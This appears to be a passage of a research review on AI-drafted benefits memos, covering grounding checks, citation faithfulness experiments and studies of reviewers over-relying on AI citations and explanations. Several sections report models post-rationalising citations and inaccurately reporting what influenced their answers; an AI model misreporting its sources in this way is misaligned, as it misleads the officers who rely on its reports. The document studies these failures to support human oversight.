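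Each model received the same data with two kinds of request, one for an academic examination of the causal relationships and one for management advice. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it named a specific problem with inferring a cause, such as another factor that could explain the result. Between 91.7% and 100% of the academic responses were cautious, depending on the model, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% of the advisory ones.

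Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user wanted a recommendation or help explaining one, and only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference in wording only after seeing the results, so the effect of the wording needs a separate test.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the advisory responses, since only the academic request told the models to think about causes. But that makes asking about causes a fairly clear remedy. When Okumura followed the advice with one sentence asking the model to reconsider it in terms of causal relationships, between 73.3% and 100% of the new responses were cautious. The models could identify the problem but usually didn't mention it unless asked.

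An office could automatically ask a model that question before a person sees the draft. Okumura measured whether the responses mentioned a causal problem, not whether the recommendations improved. All six scenarios were about firms adopting AI. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, also graded every response. Okumura's grades matched the model's on 90% of a sample of 50, but all 50 were advisory responses written by Claude Opus 4.7.

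### What the memo has to assume

The corrected memo makes no causal claim. Its problem is the step from "200 metres on good days" to "the mobility test is not met". Writing out that step shows what it needs:

| Premise | Basis |
|---|---|
| In March, the applicant could walk up to 200 metres unaided on good days | S1 |
| On other days, the applicant could still walk 50 metres | None in the file |
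| The applicant can still do this after the change reported in May | None in the file, and S3 gives a reason to doubt it |
| Someone who can walk 50 metres this often can do so "reliably" | The office's guidance, if it defines the word |

The words "up to" leave even more open than the table suggests, because they give a maximum but no minimum. Suppose two days in five are good. The assessor's sentence would be true of someone who manages 50 metres every day, and also of someone who falls short on every bad day and some good ones. Only the first person can reliably walk 50 metres, so checking the sentence against S1 can't decide the case.

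GopherCite could not present an argument of this kind because it supported each answer with a single quotation. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that some claims need several pieces of evidence, or an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. An office could require the drafting model to supply both and to mark every premise as coming from a document, from the rule or from neither. The grounding check could then test the premises that come from documents, and the officer would see which premises are assumptions.

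A model can still leave out a premise, or word one so broadly that it hides the difficulty. For example, "The applicant's walking ability is adequate" would complete the argument but give the officer no useful information. A neat list of premises also doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation. The officer can use the list mainly to decide what to ask the doctor.

### Values and forecasts

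The doctor may not be able to answer, and the officer will then have to decide under uncertainty. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 40% chance that the applicant qualifies. Let *p* be that chance, *h* the harm of refusing someone who qualifies, and *c* the cost of paying someone who doesn't. Granting the allowance does less expected harm than refusing it when

*p* > *c* / (*h* + *c*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the officer should refuse. If wrongly refusing someone is three times as bad as wrongly granting, the threshold is 25% and the officer should grant. Both conclusions rest on the same evidence and the same estimate, and differ only in how much weight each mistake is given. Nothing in the applicant's file can settle that weighting, though the law may settle it through its rules on who has to prove what.

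In policy work, values often appear as a choice of emphasis. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, their 2026 guidelines for AlgorithmWatch, compare two answers to a question about the best way to reduce traffic congestion. One recommends charging drivers because it is efficient, and the other recommends expanding public transport because it serves all income groups. Both are factually defensible, so a fact check could pass either one without showing the reader that "best" had two meanings.

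Helming and Marsh recommend repeating the request with a different stated concern or audience to see whether the recommendation changes. They also ask users to keep a short record of what they accepted from the chatbot, what they doubted and which other ways of framing the problem they considered. This lets whoever approves the work see the choice of values and disagree with it. Helming and Marsh warn against treating similar answers given to several colleagues as independent agreement, because the colleagues may have used the same model with similar prompts.

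A recommendation can also depend on a forecast that checking sources can't verify. If a memo recommends a one-year award because the doctor expects an operation to restore the applicant's mobility, a check can confirm that the doctor wrote this, but not that the operation will work. Past results of the same operation would make the forecast better informed, but the officer would still be making a prediction about one person.

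### Sorting what a check can decide

A natural response is to have software handle the statements that a fixed test can settle and people handle the rest. Someone still has to do the sorting, and with thousands of rules it is tempting to give that job to a language model too.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, found that models are unreliable at telling whether a fixed procedure can settle a condition or whether it needs judgement. He broke rules into single conditions and asked four models to classify each one. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose "material" conflicts of interest within three business days. Software can count the days, but deciding which conflicts are material takes judgement.

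The models' classifications agreed almost perfectly on clear cases (kappas of 0.92 to 0.99), but much less on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance (0.20 to 0.50). GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones a fixed procedure could settle, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way.

Automating only the conditions that all four models call checkable can still include matters of judgement. On the regulatory text, 97% of the conditions chosen this way were checkable, though the method found only about a fifth of the checkable ones. On 73 conditions from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit, the models tended to make the same mistake, treating matters of judgement as checkable, and their unanimous choices were right 83% of the time. Calling every condition checkable would have been right 67% of the time.

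More detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often on the regulatory text, but the added agreement was not trustworthy. The models were right on 57.7% of the 71 conditions where they newly agreed, whereas calling all 71 checkable would have been right 74.6% of the time.

Rhodes works for a company in this field, and a language model supplied the "correct" labels for the regulatory text. But the disagreement between models doesn't depend on those labels, and it was similar on 53 rules that a person sorted separately. The four models are no longer new, but a more recent reasoning model that he added called matters of judgement checkable even more often. The result for the credit agent is less certain because only 24 of its conditions needed judgement.

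His own remedy, COVER, has a model write the check and then tests how the check behaves. The check must use information that the agent can't write itself. Its result must change when the relevant facts change, and stay the same when only the wording changes. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent without having obtained it. COVER leaves this rule to a judge because the agent itself fills in the record's consent field.

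On the credit agent's rules, COVER accepted 20 conditions, 3 of them wrongly, while unanimous agreement accepted 41, 7 of them wrongly. COVER was therefore right about as often (85% compared with 83%) but automated about half as many conditions. It also can't determine whether a check covers everything a condition requires.

The benefits rule could easily mislead a model in the same way, because it contains a number. Software can compare 200 with 50 and report that the applicant passes, which is roughly the mistake in the memo. Applying the word "reliably" takes judgement. But the office applies the same rule to every applicant, so experienced officers can sort its conditions once, by hand. Rhodes is concerned with systems that must sort unfamiliar rules as they run, with nobody reviewing the result.

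A narrow check is still useful, since it could have caught two of the four faults in the original memo. But the result needs to include the check's scope, because an officer who sees only "Passed" may assume that the check covered the refusal. A more useful notice for the corrected memo would be: "The cited documents support the first three sentences. This check did not test whether the documents are accurate or up to date, or whether the applicant should be refused."

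## Does a supporting citation show what the AI relied on?

The notice proposed for the corrected memo states that the cited documents support the first three sentences. A grounding check provides no evidence that the system used those documents to reach its recommendation, because the result is the same whether or not a document influenced the sentence that cites it. An officer might still read the citations as a record that the system weighed the assessment, the letter and the payslips before recommending refusal.

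Citation faithfulness is whether the AI used the cited source to produce the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model received the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. Grounding checks test only whether the document supports the claim.

The paper illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. A model can answer "Berlin" from its training, then look for a document that mentions Berlin and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. If the document names Berlin as the capital, it supports the claim, but the citation is unfaithful, and the output looks the same as if the model had taken the answer from the document. If the document only praises Berlin's nightlife, it doesn't support the claim, and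 a grounding check should catch this.

A model's training data is very unlikely to include this applicant's income, so a correct figure of 1,450 almost certainly came from the file. Post-rationalisation is more plausible for general statements, such as how quickly a medical condition usually worsens. It could also affect the recommendation, if the model tends to associate a figure like 200 metres with refusal and then cites whatever passages support refusing.

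### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to a document shouldn't make a model cite it for an unchanged answer. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to give cited answers, on 1,444 questions that Wikipedia can answer:

1. The model received a question and five passages, and wrote an answer with citations attached to short phrases.
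2. The researchers copied a cited phrase onto the end of another passage. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the phrase was "Carl Weathers".
3. The model answered again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. If the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

In the *Rocky* example, the altered passage described Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model cited that passage and two of the original sources for the actor's name.

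The model cited 12% of altered passages that came from unrelated questions and 55% of altered passages that it had already cited for something else. The rate was highest, at 57%, for altered passages that it had judged relevant but had not cited.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a finding about current systems in general. But the figure is how often one model cited a planted passage under the most misleading condition. It doesn't show that 57% of the model's original citations were unfaithful, because the original sources may well have supplied those answers.

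The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), adds a check on whether the altered passages alone could have supplied the answers. Given only the altered passage, the model produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when given the originally cited passages. So the planted words were usually not enough to produce the answer, though they may sometimes have served as a hint.

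### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The researchers then took four words from one of the model's sentences and added them to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

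They also added a control, which measures how often the model cites the passage when it doesn't contain the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

In the main version of the test, the control is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the researchers set the model to give the same output for the same prompt, so it again leaves the passage uncited.

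The control made a large difference in another version, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited the passage every time, because the researchers had selected passages it already cited. With the planted words, it cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, counting citations for any sentence, which would look like widespread post-rationalisation without the control.

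Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents that other researchers had developed from the same base model. Those researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired results, to train the agents to search for information and answer correctly. The table shows the percentage of claims for which each model cited the planted passage in the main test.

| Dataset | Source of passages | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
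|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one in seven of the base model's citations on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. That fits two of the three Wikipedia datasets, but the rate on the third, QAMPARI, is closer to one in eleven.

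None of the agents cited detectably more faithfully than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, since the training rewarded correct answers but did not reward citing the right passage. The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement. The agents also had to use five passages chosen for them, and they might cite differently when they search for themselves.

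### Why the two figures differ

Differences in scoring explain part of the drop from 57% to about one in seven. Wallat and colleagues discarded cases in which the original phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. That left 476 of 702 cases, and the model cited the altered passage in 273 of them (57%). Dividing by all 702, as Khan and Bhuyan's method would, gives about 39%. The control doesn't explain the drop, because it is zero in the version of the test that corresponds to the 57%.

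Command R+ could also cite several passages for the same phrase, and cited three on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping a genuine source. Qwen could cite only one, so the altered passage had to replace the original. The models, datasets and rules for choosing which words to plant differed too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

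Both figures also depend on how we interpret a citation of the altered passage. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer from the passages, and after the planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. They acknowledge that citing it might count as following instructions, and they haven't checked by hand how often that interpretation applies. The test also measures only which passage the model cites. The model may have taken Heath Ledger's name from the article about him both times, so a changed citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

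### Changing a source

A tester can check more directly where an answer came from by changing the relevant fact in the sources and asking the question again. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) did this with numbers, mostly dates, that appeared in both the retrieved passages and the model's answer. If the model repeats the changed number, it used the passages, but if it gives the original number, the researchers count the claim as coming from memory.

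When researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the source passages, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967. Its citation for the iPhone answer is faithful even though the answer is false.

Across six open models with at most about 15 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects evidence that looks wrong, which is often sensible to do.

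The tester also has to change the fact everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first left the passages' titles unedited, so a model could still read the true date there. Correcting this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%. An office that changed the income on a payslip would also have to change any bank statement showing the same payment.

Abbas and colleagues found that entailment models couldn't tell whether a claim came from the answering model's memory or from the passages. They attribute this to answering models choosing sources that agree with what they have written. But in this experiment the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory, so an accurate grounding check should have caught them. The result seems to have more to do with how poorly those entailment models handle dates. The argument is stronger for unedited sources, because they contain the fact and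 even a perfect grounding check would pass both kinds of claim.

### Removing a source

A tester can also remove a source and see whether the answer changes. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (*Did the Model Use That?*, 2026) asked each question four more times after removing the information they were testing. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to when the information was included, but at most once in the four runs without it. If the model still gave that answer in at least three of the four runs, they counted the information as not influential.

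Removing one document at a time can miss a source that the model used. Suppose a payslip and a bank statement both show the applicant's income. The model can still report 1,450 if either one is missing, so neither appears to have any influence when removed on its own. Removing both would show that the figure came from the file, but the number of combinations to test doubles with each added document, reaching 1,024 for ten documents. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines approximations that need less computation, both for cases like this and for documents that matter only in combination.

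*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which the citations don't match the results of the removal test. A model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time. One of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

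Even a well-designed removal test shows only whether the answer depends on the source. A model might draw on a document while writing and still have given the same answer without it. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, argue that finding out whether a model drew on a document requires looking inside the model. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on simple factual questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, then swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts affected its decision to cite. This decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal activity as it gave the answer mattered less than they had expected. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering, though the evidence comes from one small model.

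Asking the model what it relied on doesn't work well either. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to list the information their answer depended on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models reported this in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, reported it more often, but they also often listed suggestions that had made no difference. Training on the results of removal tests raised four open models' balanced accuracy on this task to between 85% and 90%. Until such training is common, inaccurate reporting also limits a proposal by Wallat and colleagues to let models cite "model memory" as a source. The label would show an officer which statements to look up only if models applied it accurately.

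### When the origin matters to a reviewer

For a fact such as the applicant's income, it arguably doesn't matter where the model got the claim. The payslips are equally good evidence whether or not the model used them, and an officer who has read them no longer has to trust the model. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. That seems too strong for a payslip. But a model that generates a claim first and then searches for support may pass over documents that contradict it, so the officer still has a reason to look for contrary evidence.

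Where the model got its view matters more when the officer treats the model as a second opinion. Suppose an earlier caseworker wrote that the applicant could probably manage 50 metres on most days, and the memo agrees. That agreement adds some support if the model would have reached the same view from the other documents, but none if it copied the view from the caseworker's note. Zhou and colleagues make this distinction about users' suggestions, and it applies equally to opinions in a case file.

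What the system relied on matters most when the officer wants to know why it recommended refusal, or whether a reply from the doctor would change its recommendation. The corrected memo cites the May letter, but the system might recommend refusal whatever the letter said. The office could test this by running the system several times on the original file, then several times on a copy in which the letter says that the applicant can't walk 50 metres on most days. If the system recommends refusal just as often, its recommendation isn't responding to the evidence that the rule depends on. Someone first has to work out whether the changed letter should change the recommendation, because it shouldn't if the applicant's income alone rules out the allowance.

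For this purpose the officer doesn't need to know what happened inside the model. *The Deterministic Horizon* likewise holds that trust depends on whether the output would change if the cited document were unavailable. The internal evidence that van Dort and Heuss call for matters more to someone who must establish whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

What influenced the model's draft matters little if the officer works through the evidence independently, because the officer makes the decision and has to justify it from the file and the rule. It matters much more if the officer accepts the refusal because the memo's reasoning looks sound, since the cited documents may have had nothing to do with the recommendation. An office that expects its officers to rely on the memos could run the altered-letter test on a sample of past files before adopting the system, and again whenever it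 changes the model.

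## How do reviewers treat material that arrives with citations or a check's verdict?

Showing an officer citations, the cited passages, an AI's explanation of why each claim holds, or a check's verdict alongside a memo's claims could change how closely the officer reads. Most research on reviewers concerns citations, explanations or AI recommendations, so it applies only partly to a grounding check. Irons and colleagues came closest to testing a verdict, because they told some participants that a second AI would check each answer.

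### The whole article, three passages or an explanation

Irons and colleagues recruited 162 people in the United States to judge answers an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as where a study took place and its main finding. The system's real answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

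| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| Judgements that were right (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Seconds per judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Correct answers accepted (%, estimated) | 91 | 84 | 98 |
| Wrong answers caught (%, estimated) | 74 | 81 | 40 |

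The last two rows are estimates that follow from the first two. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong and *m* the share of wrong answers that people accept. Accepting a correct answer raises acceptance and accuracy equally, so the gap between them comes only from the wrong answers:

acceptance − accuracy = *wm* − *w*(1 − *m*) = *w*(2*m* − 1)

For the explanation group, the gap is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057. With *w* at 0.3, *m* is about 0.6, so these participants caught about 40% of the wrong answers. Irons and colleagues report that this group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

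Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the explanation group made up for its missed errors by accepting nearly every correct answer. Balanced accuracy was about 82% with the article and with the passages, and 69% with the explanation. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest overall accuracy (92%, against 89% with the article). An office that tracks overall accuracy could therefore conclude that explanations help, even when its officers miss most of the errors.

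The group with passages, by contrast, mildly under-relied on the answers. It accepted fewer answers than were correct, and by the estimate above it rejected about one correct answer in six. This may be because three paragraphs don't always contain enough to confirm an answer.

The instructions in this experiment told participants that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the explanations came from GPT-OSS-20B, the same model that had written the answers, and the researchers had prompted it to justify each answer rather than check it. Sometimes it explained that an answer was wrong anyway. But when it defended a wrong answer, participants had no article to compare it with, so it was not unreasonable for them to trust what they believed was an independent check. The experiment is better evidence of how people respond when a check wrongly approves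 an answer and gives fluent reasons than of how often a working check would mislead them.

The researchers also excluded articles for which a participant hardly used the supporting material. In the passage and explanation groups, participants had to open it for at least four of the five answers. The results therefore describe people who looked at the material, which a busy officer may not do.

The groups were similarly accurate on short facts, such as a location, but the explanation group was less accurate than the article group on lists and summaries, which require a reader to combine several parts of the text. Irons and colleagues made this comparison after the main analysis and call it preliminary. If the pattern holds, explanations would do the most harm on the claims that are hardest to verify, such as a sentence about how the applicant's mobility has changed.

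Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Their confidence in their own judgements was about the same in all three groups. Those shown explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the passages or the article, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more. Irons and colleagues suggest that people accepted more answers, inferred that the system must be accurate, and then perhaps read less critically. They measured trust only once, at the end, so this order of events is a guess.

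### Finding errors with the source on the screen

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers the source itself. Each of their 2,784 online participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A sentence above each table gave one figure "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, for which four of the stated figures were wrong.

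How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, about 77% of numbers that were in the table but belonged to a different year or type of emission, and 31% of figures that broke one of the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. Similarly, a benefits officer would probably spot 1,540 in place of 1,450, but would find it harder to see that "200 metres on good days" doesn't settle whether someone can walk 50 metres reliably. An experienced officer, though, knows the rule far better than these participants knew emissions accounting.

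Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to reject a figure. Half the participants had to type the correct value, while the rest only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The paper's abstract emphasises the missed errors, which is fair if those are an office's main concern, but the extra work did not make people's judgements less accurate overall.

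About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitude towards AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity.

However, the design gave sceptics an advantage. Since four of the seven scored figures were wrong, someone who rejected everything would have scored 57% and someone who accepted everything 43%. Where only one claim in ten is unsupported, rejecting too much lowers accuracy far more, and the sceptics' lead could shrink or reverse. The researchers measured attitudes but could not assign them, so another trait correlated with scepticism may explain part of the difference.

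Two other changes had no meaningful effect. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people were already trying or because it was small and unlikely to be won. The researchers also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, expecting first impressions to last. People who started with three wrong figures judged the later ones about as well as people who started with three correct figures.

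### Citations that few people open

Beck's participants could hardly avoid seeing the source, whereas someone reading an AI's answer usually sees only a link or a citation number and has to decide whether to follow it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether the number of citations alone affects trust. In their study, 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were cut to three sentences where necessary, and the researchers' software added zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations from the top web search results for the answer, while others saw citations from earlier participants' questions, so those citations might be unrelated to the answer.

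Answers with citations received higher trust ratings than answers without them. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. For the rest, they could not have known whether a citation was relevant. Any real difference in trust between random and relevant citations must therefore come from participants who saw at least one address, perhaps because an odd one made them doubt later answers too.

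People had less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that distrust leads people to check, though an odd web address could also have caused the distrust.

The experiment measured trust rather than mistakes. The researchers planted no wrong answers, and if most of ChatGPT's answers were right, trusting them more may have done no harm. The experiment also defined "checking" as viewing a citation's address rather than reading the page. Still, the study shows that a citation can reassure readers who know nothing about its content. In the original benefits memo, the "(S1)" after the income figure could have reassured an officer who never opened the March assessment.

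Other evidence suggests that good citations can make reviewers more careful. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered questions with an AI's help. Participants over-relied on the AI less when its answers listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had chosen sources that contained correct information. A system that attaches weak or irrelevant sources might not have the same benefit, and few readers would open the sources to check them.

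### When the evidence is one click away

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues found that participants read much more. The researchers gave 208 people eight claims each from fact-checking websites. An AI system labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Two documents containing the evidence appeared in boxes on the same screen. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. The verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

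Opening a document took one click, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three opened none. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, including the AI's verdict and explanation.

In early trials, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true and set no time limit. Participants were so absorbed in the evidence that they paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict and added a limit of five minutes per claim, partly to make participants consider the system at all. Reviewers who ignore automated advice are rare in this literature, but a short document and unhurried reading seem to have been enough to produce that behavior here.

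Even with the evidence on the screen, participants over-relied on the AI's verdict, using it 35.7% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73.4% when it was right. They also did not use about a quarter of the correct verdicts, though choosing more research carried no penalty and may have been sensible caution.

The researchers compared three kinds of explanation. Participants who read why the AI had reached its verdict used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for those who read what made it more or less certain and 35.5% for those who saw only the verdict and the percentage. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whereas Irons and colleagues found a large effect. In this study, the explanations pointed to particular parts of the evidence, which participants could then read for themselves, while Irons's explanation group had only the explanation.

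Explanations reduced how much participants read. Of those who saw only the verdict and percentage, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given an explanation. The study found no measurable harm from reading less, but it used two short documents and was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed smaller ones. The result might also differ for a case file of several hundred pages.

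The certainty score may be more relevant to a grounding check, since many checks return one. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that high and low scores were equally common among right and wrong verdicts. The score therefore did not indicate whether a verdict was right, but participants had no way to discover this. They used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. An officer who sees "92% supported" beside a sentence also cannot tell whether the score is informative unless the office has tested the scores on its own files.

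The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants also took statistics as a sign that a document was respectable. A precise figure like "200 metres" may make an assessment seem more reliable than it is.

### Reasons for a matter of judgement

The experiments described so far asked people to verify facts, but the benefits officer also has to decide whether to accept a recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment on that kind of decision with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. The 228 participants, 72 of them experts connected with MIT Solve, screened 48 real applications to a health competition. Each participant worked under two of three conditions: alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the application, and with both the recommendation and GPT-4's written reasons. Everyone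 could read the full text, and a timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application.

People working alone, without seeing the AI's recommendation, agreed with it 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw the bare recommendation and 75% when they also saw the reasons. The reasons added very little on average, but they mattered for one kind of recommendation, as this table of pass rates shows.

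| AI's recommendation | Passed by people working alone (%) | Change with recommendation only (points) | Change with reasons too (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0 | +10.4 | +10.4 |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7 | −22.9 | −19.6 |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76.3 | −20.3 | −31.8 |

The factual criteria included whether the applicant had at least a prototype. The judgement criteria were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. People working alone disagreed most with rejections on the judgement criteria, and written reasons persuaded people to reject noticeably more applications on those criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

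Agreeing more with the AI isn't necessarily a mistake. These applications had no correct answer, so the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with ratings from outside judges. The revised paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that people with either kind of AI help screened better than people alone. Adding reasons didn't improve screening further, and may have led people to reject more of the unusual applications with high potential.

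The result suggests that well-written reasons would influence the benefits officer most on whether the applicant can walk "reliably", which the file can't settle. An officer with more than two and a half minutes might be less swayed by them, but the experiment had no untimed condition.

Explanations can also expose a fault. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants made lending decisions using an AI's predictions of who would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or people who were not white, participants became more likely to override its profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. GPT-4's reasons in the screening experiment were written to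 justify a recommendation and did not reveal how the model had reached it. That difference could explain why GPT-4's reasons mostly helped people agree, while the explanations in Chan's study helped them object.

### Experts who had already formed a view

Many of these participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. Participants had a ten-second limit for half of the images in each round.

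The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In 560 judgements with AI help, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 and abandoned a correct view in the other 38. The paper's automation bias rate of about 7% is those 38 cases out of all 560 judgements.

That rate probably understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. In many of the 560 judgements, the participant started out wrong or the AI was right, so wrong advice could not have changed a correct answer. But some participants might have switched without the advice, because people's estimates vary when they look at the same image twice. The researchers had no second round without AI to show how often that would have happened.

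More of the 67 switches did harm than good, but the average error of the estimates fell with AI help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An aid can improve estimates on average and still move some of them to the wrong side of the threshold that determines a patient's test or an applicant's allowance.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated how much weight the AI's number carried:

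final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

For someone with the same earlier view, the final estimate was therefore about 4.4 points higher if the AI's estimate was 10 points higher. Under time pressure, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common (19 in each condition), but the average error after them was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

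More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, although the confidence result was borderline statistically significant. The researchers found participants strikingly reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first view, whether the advice was right or wrong. Half the participants in Irons's or Beck's experiments might have behaved similarly if they had known the subject and written down an answer first, but neither experiment tested that.

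The experiment used AI estimates, with no citations or check of sources, so it is only indirectly relevant to a grounding check. The relevant finding is that a number on the screen can affect an expert's judgement even after the expert has made one.

### Claims that carry no flag

A grounding check usually flags a few claims and leaves the rest unmarked. The officer will presumably look at the flagged claims. It's harder to predict how the officer will read the others, and he or she may miss an error in them because the check didn't flag it.

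In Skitka's flight simulation, students with a monitoring aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students without one did. Reviewers may likewise miss errors that a check fails to flag. But an officer may do better than the students, because a memo stays on the screen, while the students had to fly as they watched the gauges and the events soon passed.

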